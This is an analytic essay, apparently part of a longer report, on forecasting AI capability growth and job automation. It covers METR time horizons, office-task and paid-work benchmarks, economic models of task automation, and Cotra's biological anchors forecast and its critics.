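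Later measurements are evidence against the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid that starts near zero reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Horizons were between one and two hours in the first half of 2025, so an inflection in June implied a ceiling of a few hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the paper's data, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, though on different tasks.

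Extrapolation was more accurate. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The long-run trend alone gave somewhat less than 20 hours. By March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low, but the November figure is close to 24 hours.

The two-part model is harder to test. At its inflection point, reasoning would have reached half its ceiling, so the horizon could at most roughly double after June 2026. METR's rate implies that the horizon grew about 2.6-fold between June and November. But METR fits that rate to models from a longer period, so it can't show whether growth slowed in the last few months. Measurements from the first half of 2027 should be enough to test the model, because by then exponential growth would put the horizon well above the two-part model's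 maximum.

A bend in the trend is easy to miss until it is close. The table compares possible ceilings for a horizon that originally doubled every 3.6 months and has now reached 27 hours.

| Ceiling | Growth rate now, compared with the original | Months to 54 hours | Months to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| 270 hours | 90% | 4.2 | 14 |
| 150 hours | 82% | 4.9 | never |

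Nobody could reliably tell these growth rates apart with intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. The choice of ceiling changes the date for reaching 54 hours by little more than a month, but depending on the ceiling, a month-long task could be less than ten months away, 14 months away or out of reach. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds a similar result with METR's actual data, as four reasonable curves fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts. METR's series therefore gives fairly good dates for the next doubling or two. Beyond that, a forecaster needs reasons to expect growth to continue, such as planned data centers and new training methods.

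### The missing link to compute

The compute trend is the best-understood reason to expect growth, so it would help to know how the time horizon responds to compute. Costa tried to build a forecast based on that relationship but found that the public data could not support one. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026, chosen for their importance and for this purpose, so the set is not complete.

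| Systems in Costa's audit | Total | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Outsiders can estimate the compute used for open-weight systems, whose trained models anyone can download, but METR's series did not cover any of those in the sample. The leading closed models have horizons, but their developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and the sample has no compute estimate for any closed model from 2026. Costa could draw a line through the seven systems that have both a horizon and a compute estimate, but they come from a narrow period and differ in data, methods and design as well as compute. The line can't show which of these differences lengthened the horizon.

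Most of the evidence on ability also comes from a single source, METR's series, which accounts for 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record. These 52 results share tasks, human timings and a statistical method, so a mistake in any of those would affect them all. Costa credits METR with documenting its limitations unusually well, and takes this concentration as a sign that too few other groups run comparable long-term measurements.

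A trend in measured ability therefore resolves part of the objection. It replaces a threshold in FLOP with one in hours, which an employer can at least discuss, but someone still has to say how many hours are enough. Forecasters disagree about the time horizon needed to automate coding, for instance, even though METR's tasks resemble coding more than any other job. To forecast the automation of paralegal work, they would also need the ratio between test hours and hours in a law office, which nobody has measured.

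The missing link matters most if compute growth slows. If training compute began to grow 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, forecasters couldn't tell from METR's trend line whether the horizon would double every four months, every seven or hardly at all. The line plots the horizon against release date, so extending it means assuming that everything behind past progress will continue at the same pace.

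## When a job counts as automated

Even if someone measured the ratio between test hours and hours in a law office, a forecaster could not date the automation of paralegal work without first saying what "automation" means. People use the word for at least four events:

- A model can do a task, in the sense that it often produces acceptable work.
- The model does the task so reliably that nobody has to check the result.
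- A firm adopts the model for that task.
- The job disappears.

A trend in measured ability can date when models become able to do a task, if they are tested on that task or very similar ones. It can also roughly date when models can be used without anyone checking their work, but only after the user has stated the highest failure rate they will accept. By itself, it can't date adoption or the loss of a job, which also depend on prices, regulation, the other tasks in the job and how much of the work customers want.

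### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on ordinary office tasks. It examines which of two patterns automation follows. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success rates improve slowly on tasks of every length at once.

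The researchers started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, and kept the 63% of tasks where they estimated a language model could save at least a tenth of the worker's time. An AI model then wrote short, self-contained examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The results cover more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 ratings.

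Across all models, 60% of answers were acceptable without edits, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Success depended only weakly on task length. Each tenfold increase in the time a person would need lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to 53%. Mertens and colleagues reanalyzed METR's data and found a slope of −1.08, which would reduce 60% to 34%. METR's software tasks therefore look more like a crashing wave, and the office tasks like a rising tide. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope, so the difference probably lies in the kind of work. METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers, while office tasks often have many acceptable ones.

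Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, it will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because compute growth and methods may both improve more slowly. On the other hand, their newest models are more than a year old.

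Legal work had the lowest success rate of the 22 job families, just under 50%. It showed no clear relation between success and length, though it had only 600 ratings.

These tasks were much tidier than real ones. Each prompt had about 150 words and contained all the necessary information, and the models replied once, in at most 700 words of text. They did not have to open files, find a missing document or telephone a client. The product of a week's work rarely fits in 700 words, so for the longest tasks the raters may have accepted a good outline in place of the finished work. That would make the curve look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues suspect the opposite bias, since a word limit should hurt long answers most, but they note that few answers came close to the limit.

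As with benchmark averages, the overall success rate can rise slowly while individual tasks jump at different times, so a flat curve also doesn't prove that each task improves gradually. A worker who spends all day on one of those tasks would see a sudden change. Mertens and colleagues found broadly similar gains across job families, which is better evidence that whole families of jobs won't change suddenly.

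### Why a flat curve gives a short doubling time

Mertens and colleagues describe gradual progress, but they estimate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimate of 3.6 months. The flat curve produces this combination of gradual progress and fast doubling.

A success rate of 60% is 0.41 in log-odds, and 70% is 0.85, so the best models gained 0.44. If a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds by only 0.27, a gain of 0.44 offsets an increase in length of 0.44/0.27, or 1.6, orders of magnitude. Models in late 2025 were therefore as successful on a given task as models in 2024 had been on one 43 times shorter, a difference of 5.4 doublings in 15 months. The table shows what the same 10-point improvement would imply on other curves.

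| Change in log-odds per tenfold length | Equivalent increase in task length | Doublings in 15 months | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 26,000-fold | 14.7 | 1.0 |
| −0.27 (office tasks) | 43-fold | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| −1.08 (METR's tasks) | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 11 |

On a completely flat curve, any improvement would give a doubling time of zero. Comparing doubling times between kinds of work is therefore misleading unless their curves are about equally steep. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rate. Their models never reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes, which makes them look weak even though they succeeded at 70% of 90-minute tasks.

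### The required reliability sets the date

Progress looks slower when measured by failures. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If it was 30% on 90-minute tasks in the third quarter of 2025, the time until it falls to an acceptable rate f is

years = halving time × log₂(30%/f)

| Acceptable failure rate | Years from late 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
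| 20% | 1.3 to 1.6 | 2026–2027 |
| 10% | 3.5 to 4.4 | 2029–2030 |
| 5% | 5.7 to 7.2 | 2031–2032 |
| 1% | 11 to 14 | 2036–2039 |
| 0.1% | 18 to 23 | 2043–2048 |

Extending the log-odds trend instead gives similar answers, about 4 years to reach a 10% failure rate and 11 years to reach 1%. The later dates depend on a trend observed for 15 months lasting for a decade or two, so they are best read as showing how much the date changes with the choice of failure rate.

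That choice depends mainly on what a mistake costs. If a check catches every mistake, a firm saves money by dropping it once

failure rate × cost of a mistake < cost of a check

Suppose it costs $20 to check a document. If a mistake costs $200, the firm can stop checking when the failure rate falls below 10%. If a mistake costs $2,000, it has to keep checking until the rate falls below 1%, which takes another seven to nine years at these rates of improvement. A paralegal handles both kinds of document. A clumsy cover letter is a small embarrassment, but a wrong date on a court filing can lose the case. The firm could therefore stop checking the model's letters many years before it can stop checking its court filings, even if the model's failure rate is the same for both.

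### Results on paid work

Results vary widely on tests built from longer pieces of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,320 tasks that professionals from 44 occupations wrote based on their own work. The tasks take an average of seven hours. On 220 of them, other professionals compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, the top score was 74%, according to Brand and Burnham.

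With a score of 74%, the other 26% of the work may still have been usable. A second professional, just as good as the first, would also lose many of these comparisons. In the tests by Patwardhan and colleagues, two human experts agreed on which piece of work was better 71% of the time. Ratings this noisy can show that models are improving, but not whether a failure rate has fallen to 1%.

The test in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is harder. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including 3D models, floor plans, animations and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancers more than 11.5 hours. Trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's. When the test came out in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. The test's results page,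 Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists amateurish quality and incomplete work as the most common reasons for failure.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best score by July 2026 was 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A straight line through the first and latest scores on the log-odds scale would reach 90% around the end of 2027. But the first score is based on just six successful projects. Three more successes would move the date to the spring of 2028, and three fewer would move it to the summer of 2027. The center also gave the newer models more time, larger budgets and a second AI agent to criticize their drafts, so some of the rise comes from the setup.

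In February 2026, the best models scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. They scored 30% on APEX-Agents, which Brand and Burnham also reviewed and which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Estimates of when AI would be able to do "paid digital work" would therefore have differed widely depending on the test. APEX-Agents is probably the most relevant to the paralegal, because its tasks include legal work in folders cluttered with irrelevant files. All three tests leave out the conversations in which a client explains what they want.

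On the Remote Labor Index, models' success doesn't fall as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons don't fit this kind of work. Models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Yet they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. This supports the finding that length is a poor guide to difficulty outside software. It also means employers can't use the length of a job's tasks to tell whether the job is safe from automation.

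Newer models don't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor on an adapted version of GDPval. With a gap of that size, the newer model wins about 44% of direct comparisons between the two. A firm that needs a certain standard has to test each new model rather than rely on the general trend.

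These tests also show how hard it is to check the work. For one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the job. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on earlier models so that its overall pass rate matched the evaluators'. On two newer models, the judge passed two to three times as many projects as people did. For now, a firm still needs a person to check whether AI has done such a project properly.

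### Adoption can come before reliability

A firm can profit from a model long before it can stop checking. Patwardhan and colleagues analyzed a simple arrangement in which a professional asks a model to do a task, checks the result and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. With one attempt, the expected time is

time = C + (1 − p)H

where C is the time to check, p is the model's success rate and H is the time the professional would need alone. If a seven-hour task takes one hour to check and the model succeeds half the time, the professional spends an average of 4.5 hours instead of seven. The arrangement saves time as soon as p exceeds C/H, which is one in seven here, or 14%. Even at the 15.8% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, it would pay on an 11.5-hour project if checking took less than 1.8 hours.

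A forecaster could use a capability trend to estimate when a model will cross this threshold and begin to save time. The calculation leaves out the costs of collecting the information the model needs, connecting the model to the firm's systems and satisfying regulators. Mertens and colleagues warn that these costs may be substantial, particularly for small firms. The estimated date is therefore closer to the earliest that a firm might sensibly adopt the model than to when it will do so.

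Adoption also changes the work. As scores on these tests rise, Brand and Burnham expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking them. Freelancing shows early signs of such a shift. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelancing platform Upwork, found that demand was moving between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. These findings don't show how many other projects clients stopped posting because a chatbot could do them.

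### From tasks to the whole job

Murray's *How will AI automation hit* quotes Mertens as saying that many jobs include tasks "beyond the reach of language models", so firms are more likely to reorganize the work than to eliminate it. To predict when a job will disappear, a forecaster has to know how its tasks differ in difficulty and how much they depend on one another, both of which economists have modeled.

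Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by the compute a machine needs to carry them out. Machines can do every task below a frontier I, which rises exponentially. If the tasks follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard ones, then

share of tasks left to people ∝ I^(−λ)

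where a smaller λ means a thicker tail. If the frontier grows at a constant rate, this share falls by a constant percentage each year. It falls by 1% a year in their "business as usual" scenario and never reaches zero. If there is a hardest task, however, the frontier eventually passes it and nothing is left. Korinek and Suh set this to happen after 20 years in one scenario and after five in another, to match the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for the arrival of AGI.

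*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the model, identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between the scenarios. A forecaster could know exactly how fast the frontier is rising and still not know whether full automation will happen in five years or never. This is premise 4 of the objection, applied to a whole distribution of unknown thresholds instead of one. Korinek and Suh also show that wages can collapse before every task is automated. In the five-year scenario, this happens after about three years, because machines take over tasks faster than the economy can build the capital that would keep labor scarce.

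A different model emphasizes how much the remaining tasks hold up the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat tasks as weak links, so that doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3. Unlimited free software would then raise GDP by less than 1%, because software makes up only about 2% of it. Infinite productivity at a third of all work would raise GDP by less than a fifth, and at 95% of it by a factor of about 3.6. The largest gains come only when machines take over the last few tasks.

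Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures in which machines eventually do all tasks, never do a small share of them, or come ever closer to doing all of them. When they base the simulation on the history of American business as a whole, economic growth is nearly the same in all three for the next 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes by about 2060 unless some essential tasks still need people. These dates are speculative, partly because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over. Still, the simulations show that decades of smooth growth can precede very different outcomes.

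Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the risks forward, because a model that is superhuman at one skill, such as hacking, could do great harm by breaking a single link.

By the same reasoning, steady progress on tasks can end a job suddenly. Suppose a legal case takes 20 hours of paralegal work, spread evenly over 20 tasks, and AI takes over the tasks one at a time at negligible cost. A city starts with 100 paralegals. The table compares a fixed number of cases with a number that rises in inverse proportion to the paralegal hours per case, because cheaper legal help attracts more clients.

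| Tasks done by AI | Paralegal hours per case | Paralegals, fixed number of cases | Paralegals, cases rise as hours fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 19 | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the number of legal cases is fixed, employment falls steadily and everyone can see that the job is disappearing. If demand grows as the work gets cheaper, employment doesn't change until AI takes over the last task, and then drops to zero. People could foresee that drop from a list of the tasks AI still couldn't do, but not from employment figures. Real demand probably lies between these extremes. A city may want twice as many legal cases if they cost half as much, but it is unlikely to want 20 times as many if they cost a twentieth as much.

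Several tasks can also pass from people to AI at once. If a model fails at five of them for the same reason, perhaps because it can't operate the firm's filing software, a single improvement may make it capable of all five. Reorganization costs have a similar effect. If changing the office routine costs $100,000 and each task handed to AI saves $10,000 a year, a firm that wants its money back within two years will wait until AI can do five tasks, then hand them all over together. Rules can also delay the automation of an entire job. Korinek and Suh note that society may choose to reserve some work, such as judging, for people even when machines could do it. If a court requires a person to prepare certain filings, that work can't be automated until the court changes its rule, and trends in capability can't be used to predict when that will happen.

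## Unknown thresholds as probability distributions over effective compute

Nobody knows how much effective compute it would take to automate a whole economy, or even a single law office. A forecaster can still estimate a date by assigning a probability to each possible amount. The chance that automation has happened by a given year is then the total probability assigned to amounts below the level of effective compute expected that year. Forecasters who use this method accept premise 4 of the objection, that the trend does not show where the threshold lies, so they have to get the threshold distribution from another source.

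### From a distribution to a range of dates

Let x₀ be the base-10 logarithm of today's effective compute, and F(x) the probability that the threshold's logarithm is below x. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, its logarithm after t years is x_t = x₀ + t·log(g). Then

chance of crossing by year t = (F(x_t) − F(x₀))/(1 − F(x₀))

The terms in F(x₀) account for developers having passed every level below x₀ without the event. The forecaster discards those levels and scales up the rest of the distribution to total 100%.

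Suppose effective compute is now 10²⁷ FLOP, and the forecaster's distribution for the threshold's base-10 logarithm is a bell curve with a median of 31 and a standard deviation of 2. The forecaster is about 68% confident that the threshold lies between 10²⁹ and 10³³ FLOP. Only 2% of the distribution lies below 10²⁷, so discarding that part makes little difference. The table shows the results if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

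| Years from now | Effective compute (FLOP) | Chance of a crossing by then | Chance in that year, if none before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10²⁹ | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 10³⁰ | 29% | 18% |
| 4 | 10³¹ | 49% | 28% |
| 5 | 10³² | 68% | 38% |
| 6 | 10³³ | 84% | 49% |

The last column is the hazard rate. It rises as compute approaches the levels the forecaster considers most likely, unlike the chance of rolling a 1 on a 20-sided die, which is 5% every time.

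The same distribution gives very different dates at different growth rates. The 30-fold rate below is the central case for effective compute from the second section.

| Yearly growth | Standard deviation | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 2 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 12 |
| 10-fold | 2 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 30-fold | 2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
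| 10-fold | 4 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

If the threshold distribution has a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, its 90% point requires more than 80,000 times as much effective compute as its 10% point. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it covers that range in only five years. Doubling the standard deviation widens the range to about eight years.

The forecast also changes if the event doesn't occur. If three years pass at tenfold growth without it, the forecaster rules out thresholds below 10³⁰ FLOP, and the median date moves about nine months later.

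### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would transform the world if many copies were at work. In a 2021 interview with podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra used the tenfold-growth definition, under which the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

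Cotra estimated the compute required from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. The brain has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires about once a second. If each firing is worth about one FLOP, the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the report, gives the likely range as 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra assumed a transformative model would need ten times the central figure, because human designs tend to be less efficient than biological ones.

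That is the cost of running the model, and training it costs far more. Three of Cotra's six estimates, which Cotra called anchors, are based on how much training existing neural networks need. In simplified form,

training compute = 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 10¹⁴ examples × H seconds per example = H × 10³⁰ FLOP

H is the effective horizon length, or how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model predicting the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning the strategy game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes first. Effective horizon length differs from METR's time horizon. Cotra considered short horizons of up to about 17 minutes, medium horizons of up to 12 days and long horizons of up to 32 years.

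The other three anchors are more exotic:

- **Lifetime:** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the billion seconds or so of growing up performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's adjusted median was far higher, because machine-learning models have always needed more practice than people.
- **Genome:** The model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but needs a long horizon to train.
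- **Evolution:** Developers have to repeat all the computation done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra treated the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm.

The table gives the medians and weights from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
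| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Above all the anchors | – | 10% |

Astral Codex Ten gives the short and long horizons weights of 20% and 15% instead. Either way, the middle of the distribution falls in the range of the medium-horizon anchor. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

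Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise. The lifetime and genome anchors got low weights partly because nobody trains models in the ways they assume. Cotra also gave less weight to low requirements in general, reasoning that if a transformative model cost only a billion dollars to train, someone would probably have trained it already.

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford these amounts of compute. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

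For example, if the threshold is 10³³ FLOP, the training run would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. By 2040, the price of compute and the amount required would each have halved eight times, reducing the cost to about $150 billion. Spending would have reached about $180 billion by then, so a developer could afford the run. This calculation ignores Cotra's limits on how far prices could fall and methods could improve.

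Repeating this for the whole distribution gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls the 2020 estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as about 15%.

The method can only estimate when compute becomes sufficient. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, notes that developers also have to give a model a huge number of attempts at the important tasks, which may be prohibitively difficult for work such as scientific research. He still thought the forecast was more likely to be too late than too early, because researchers might find a much cheaper method than brute-force training.

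### Other ways to place the threshold

Cotra's model has one threshold for one transformative system. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added an earlier threshold for partial automation. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that could readily do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, closing that gap would take four years. But partly automated research would speed up improvements in chips and methods. If it raised growth to two orders of magnitude a year, closing the gap would take two years.

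A wider gap between the thresholds for partial and full automation can make full automation arrive earlier. If the threshold for full automation stays the same, partial automation starts at a lower level of compute, so AI begins to speed up research sooner. Davidson's median date was 2043, ten years earlier than the corresponding date from Cotra's model.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, tries to derive a threshold from the scaling law for loss. As the removable part of a model's loss shrinks, an ideal judge has to read more text to tell the model's writing from a person's:

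tokens needed ≈ ln(odds)/removable loss per token

If the removable loss is 0.001, a judge has to read about 2,200 tokens, or roughly three pages, to be 90% sure (odds of nine to one). A model that can imitate scientists undetected for the length of a research paper can presumably do much of the thinking that goes into one. The scaling law gives the compute needed to reach the necessary loss.

This method relies more on a measured trend than the others do, but someone still has to decide how long the imitation must last. If removable loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.15, close to DeepMind's fitted value, imitating a text ten times as long takes 6.7 more orders of magnitude of compute. The resulting estimate is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because a model could do good science without writing exactly as people do.

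GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, uses a curve that relates effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do. Users choose the level of effective compute at which AI can do every task. Investors in the model spend more on compute when they expect automation to be profitable, so the position of this threshold also affects how fast compute grows toward it. This feedback makes the model more realistic than a fixed trend.

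### Whether brains are evidence about AI

Yudkowsky (2021) rejects Cotra's whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined dialogue with several forecasters. He argues that dating AGI requires knowing three things: how much computing power will be available, how fast knowledge about building AI will grow, and how much computing power AGI would take at each level of knowledge. People can graph the first but know almost nothing about the third, and Yudkowsky thinks biology doesn't help because brains and AI systems use computation so differently.

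Yudkowsky argues that although a brain runs on about 20 watts, nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. That comparison seems absurd because people know how differently brains and chips use power. He thinks comparing computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains and future AI systems use it. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example, in which a Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space and predicts spaceflight for the year when ships become as large as the moon.

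In an earlier forecast of this kind, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec's estimate left out the compute needed for training, which Cotra's included. Yudkowsky regards Cotra's change as correcting one wrong estimate with another. He argues that using several alternative calculations or wide error bars cannot fix a method that measures the wrong thing.

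Yudkowsky also doubts that a single multiplier can represent improvements in methods. Cotra's rate of improvement implies that methods became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 result by using 50 times the compute. That seems very unlikely, because in 2006 nobody knew how to train deep neural networks well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers some support for this criticism, because it attributes much of the later gain to one design change that helped most at large scale. If some abilities were out of reach of 2020 methods at any scale, a threshold for them measured in 2020 compute may not exist.

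In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method, which is to estimate a rough latest date. If brute-force training would work by a certain date, an approach that needs less compute could only bring that date forward. Yudkowsky answers that brute force might never work. In 2021 he suspected that scaling up GPT-3's exact design would stop helping at about the level one might expect of GPT-4.

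The evidence so far favors Cotra on this point. Scott Alexander's 2026 review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), finds that scaling laws have mostly held and that no new approach has made compute a poor measure of progress. Alexander considers the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 a real change, but too small to invalidate a forecast that covers so many orders of magnitude. Nobody has run Yudkowsky's exact test, because developers changed their designs and training methods as they scaled up.

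Yudkowsky was nevertheless right to expect a date earlier than 2050. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Alexander points out that this argument implies an early date whether existing methods work quickly or new ones replace them.

Yudkowsky also cites "Platt's law", a joke that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 report did with its median of 2050. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that the failures of earlier forecasts do little to undermine hers. That seems fair, since the familiar thirty-year gap is a reason to check the report's inputs but doesn't show which of them is wrong.

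### How much depends on the trend

The blogger nostalgebraist made a different criticism, that Cotra's elaborate model was mainly a way of assuming that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, developers will eventually be able to afford the compute for almost any threshold. Alexander replied that the model is still useful because it estimates when that will happen.

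Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* provides something close to a test. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 31 or 32 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, predicted each of several quantities related to Cotra's trends. The tournament had no question about the threshold, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for it and changed only the trends.

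| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute required halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of enough compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The same threshold distribution gave median dates 40 years apart, mostly because the forecasts for spending and prices differed. This supports nostalgebraist's point that the dates depend heavily on the trends, but also shows that much of the disagreement was about quantities that people can check. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and a developer had already spent more than that by 2023.

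With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they put the chance at under 4% when asked directly. The definition they used, a year of economic growth above 15%, was somewhat different from Cotra's. Even so, they probably placed the threshold higher than Cotra did, or thought that compute alone would not be enough.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra used a single number for each trend, so the final distribution left out uncertainty about growth. In the earlier example, treating tenfold and 3.6-fold growth as equally likely widens the 10% to 90% range from 1.7 to 6.6 years, for tenfold growth alone, to about 2 to 10 years.

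The comment also argues that Cotra's price trend was too optimistic, because prices had recently been halving only about every 3.5 years. One reader added that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, one factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. Chipmakers would have to stop following this cost trend long before then, so the higher thresholds could be decades further away than a simple extrapolation suggests.

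### What a wide distribution is worth

Cotra's distribution gives some probability to every level from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Critics say that a range this wide merely reflects ignorance. Before reading Cotra's report, one of these critics expected AI in very roughly 10 to 100 years, and saw little reason to change that estimate afterward.

Cotra told Filan that the alternatives were even less certain. People who extrapolate from how impressive AI seems can't agree on what to measure. Some say AI has automated 0.1% of jobs and is a thousand years from automating the rest, while others say it can already see, hear and use language, so it must be nearly there. Compared with that, a range of about 10 to 80 years is informative.

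A forecast with a wide range of dates can also be enough for a decision. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, because that would justify spending more on AI risk and working directly with current researchers. If transformative AI was at least 30 years away, the foundation would have cared more about slow projects such as education.

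The choice of weights matters most for early dates. When Cotra gave all six anchors equal weight, the median barely changed, but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed considerably. A developer who uses the forecast to decide how soon to tighten security is therefore relying on its most subjective part.

David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in 2020, objected mainly to how it combined the anchors, which *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* calls an "ecumenical" approach. Cotra treated the anchors as rival hypotheses and took a weighted average of their distributions. Independent measurements of the same quantity would usually be combined into one narrower estimate. For example, averaging two bell curves centered on 10³² and 10³⁷, each with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, gives a standard deviation of 3.2, while combining them as measurements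 gives 1.4. Averaging seems safer here, since at most one anchor is likely to be right and all of them depend on similar assumptions about brains.

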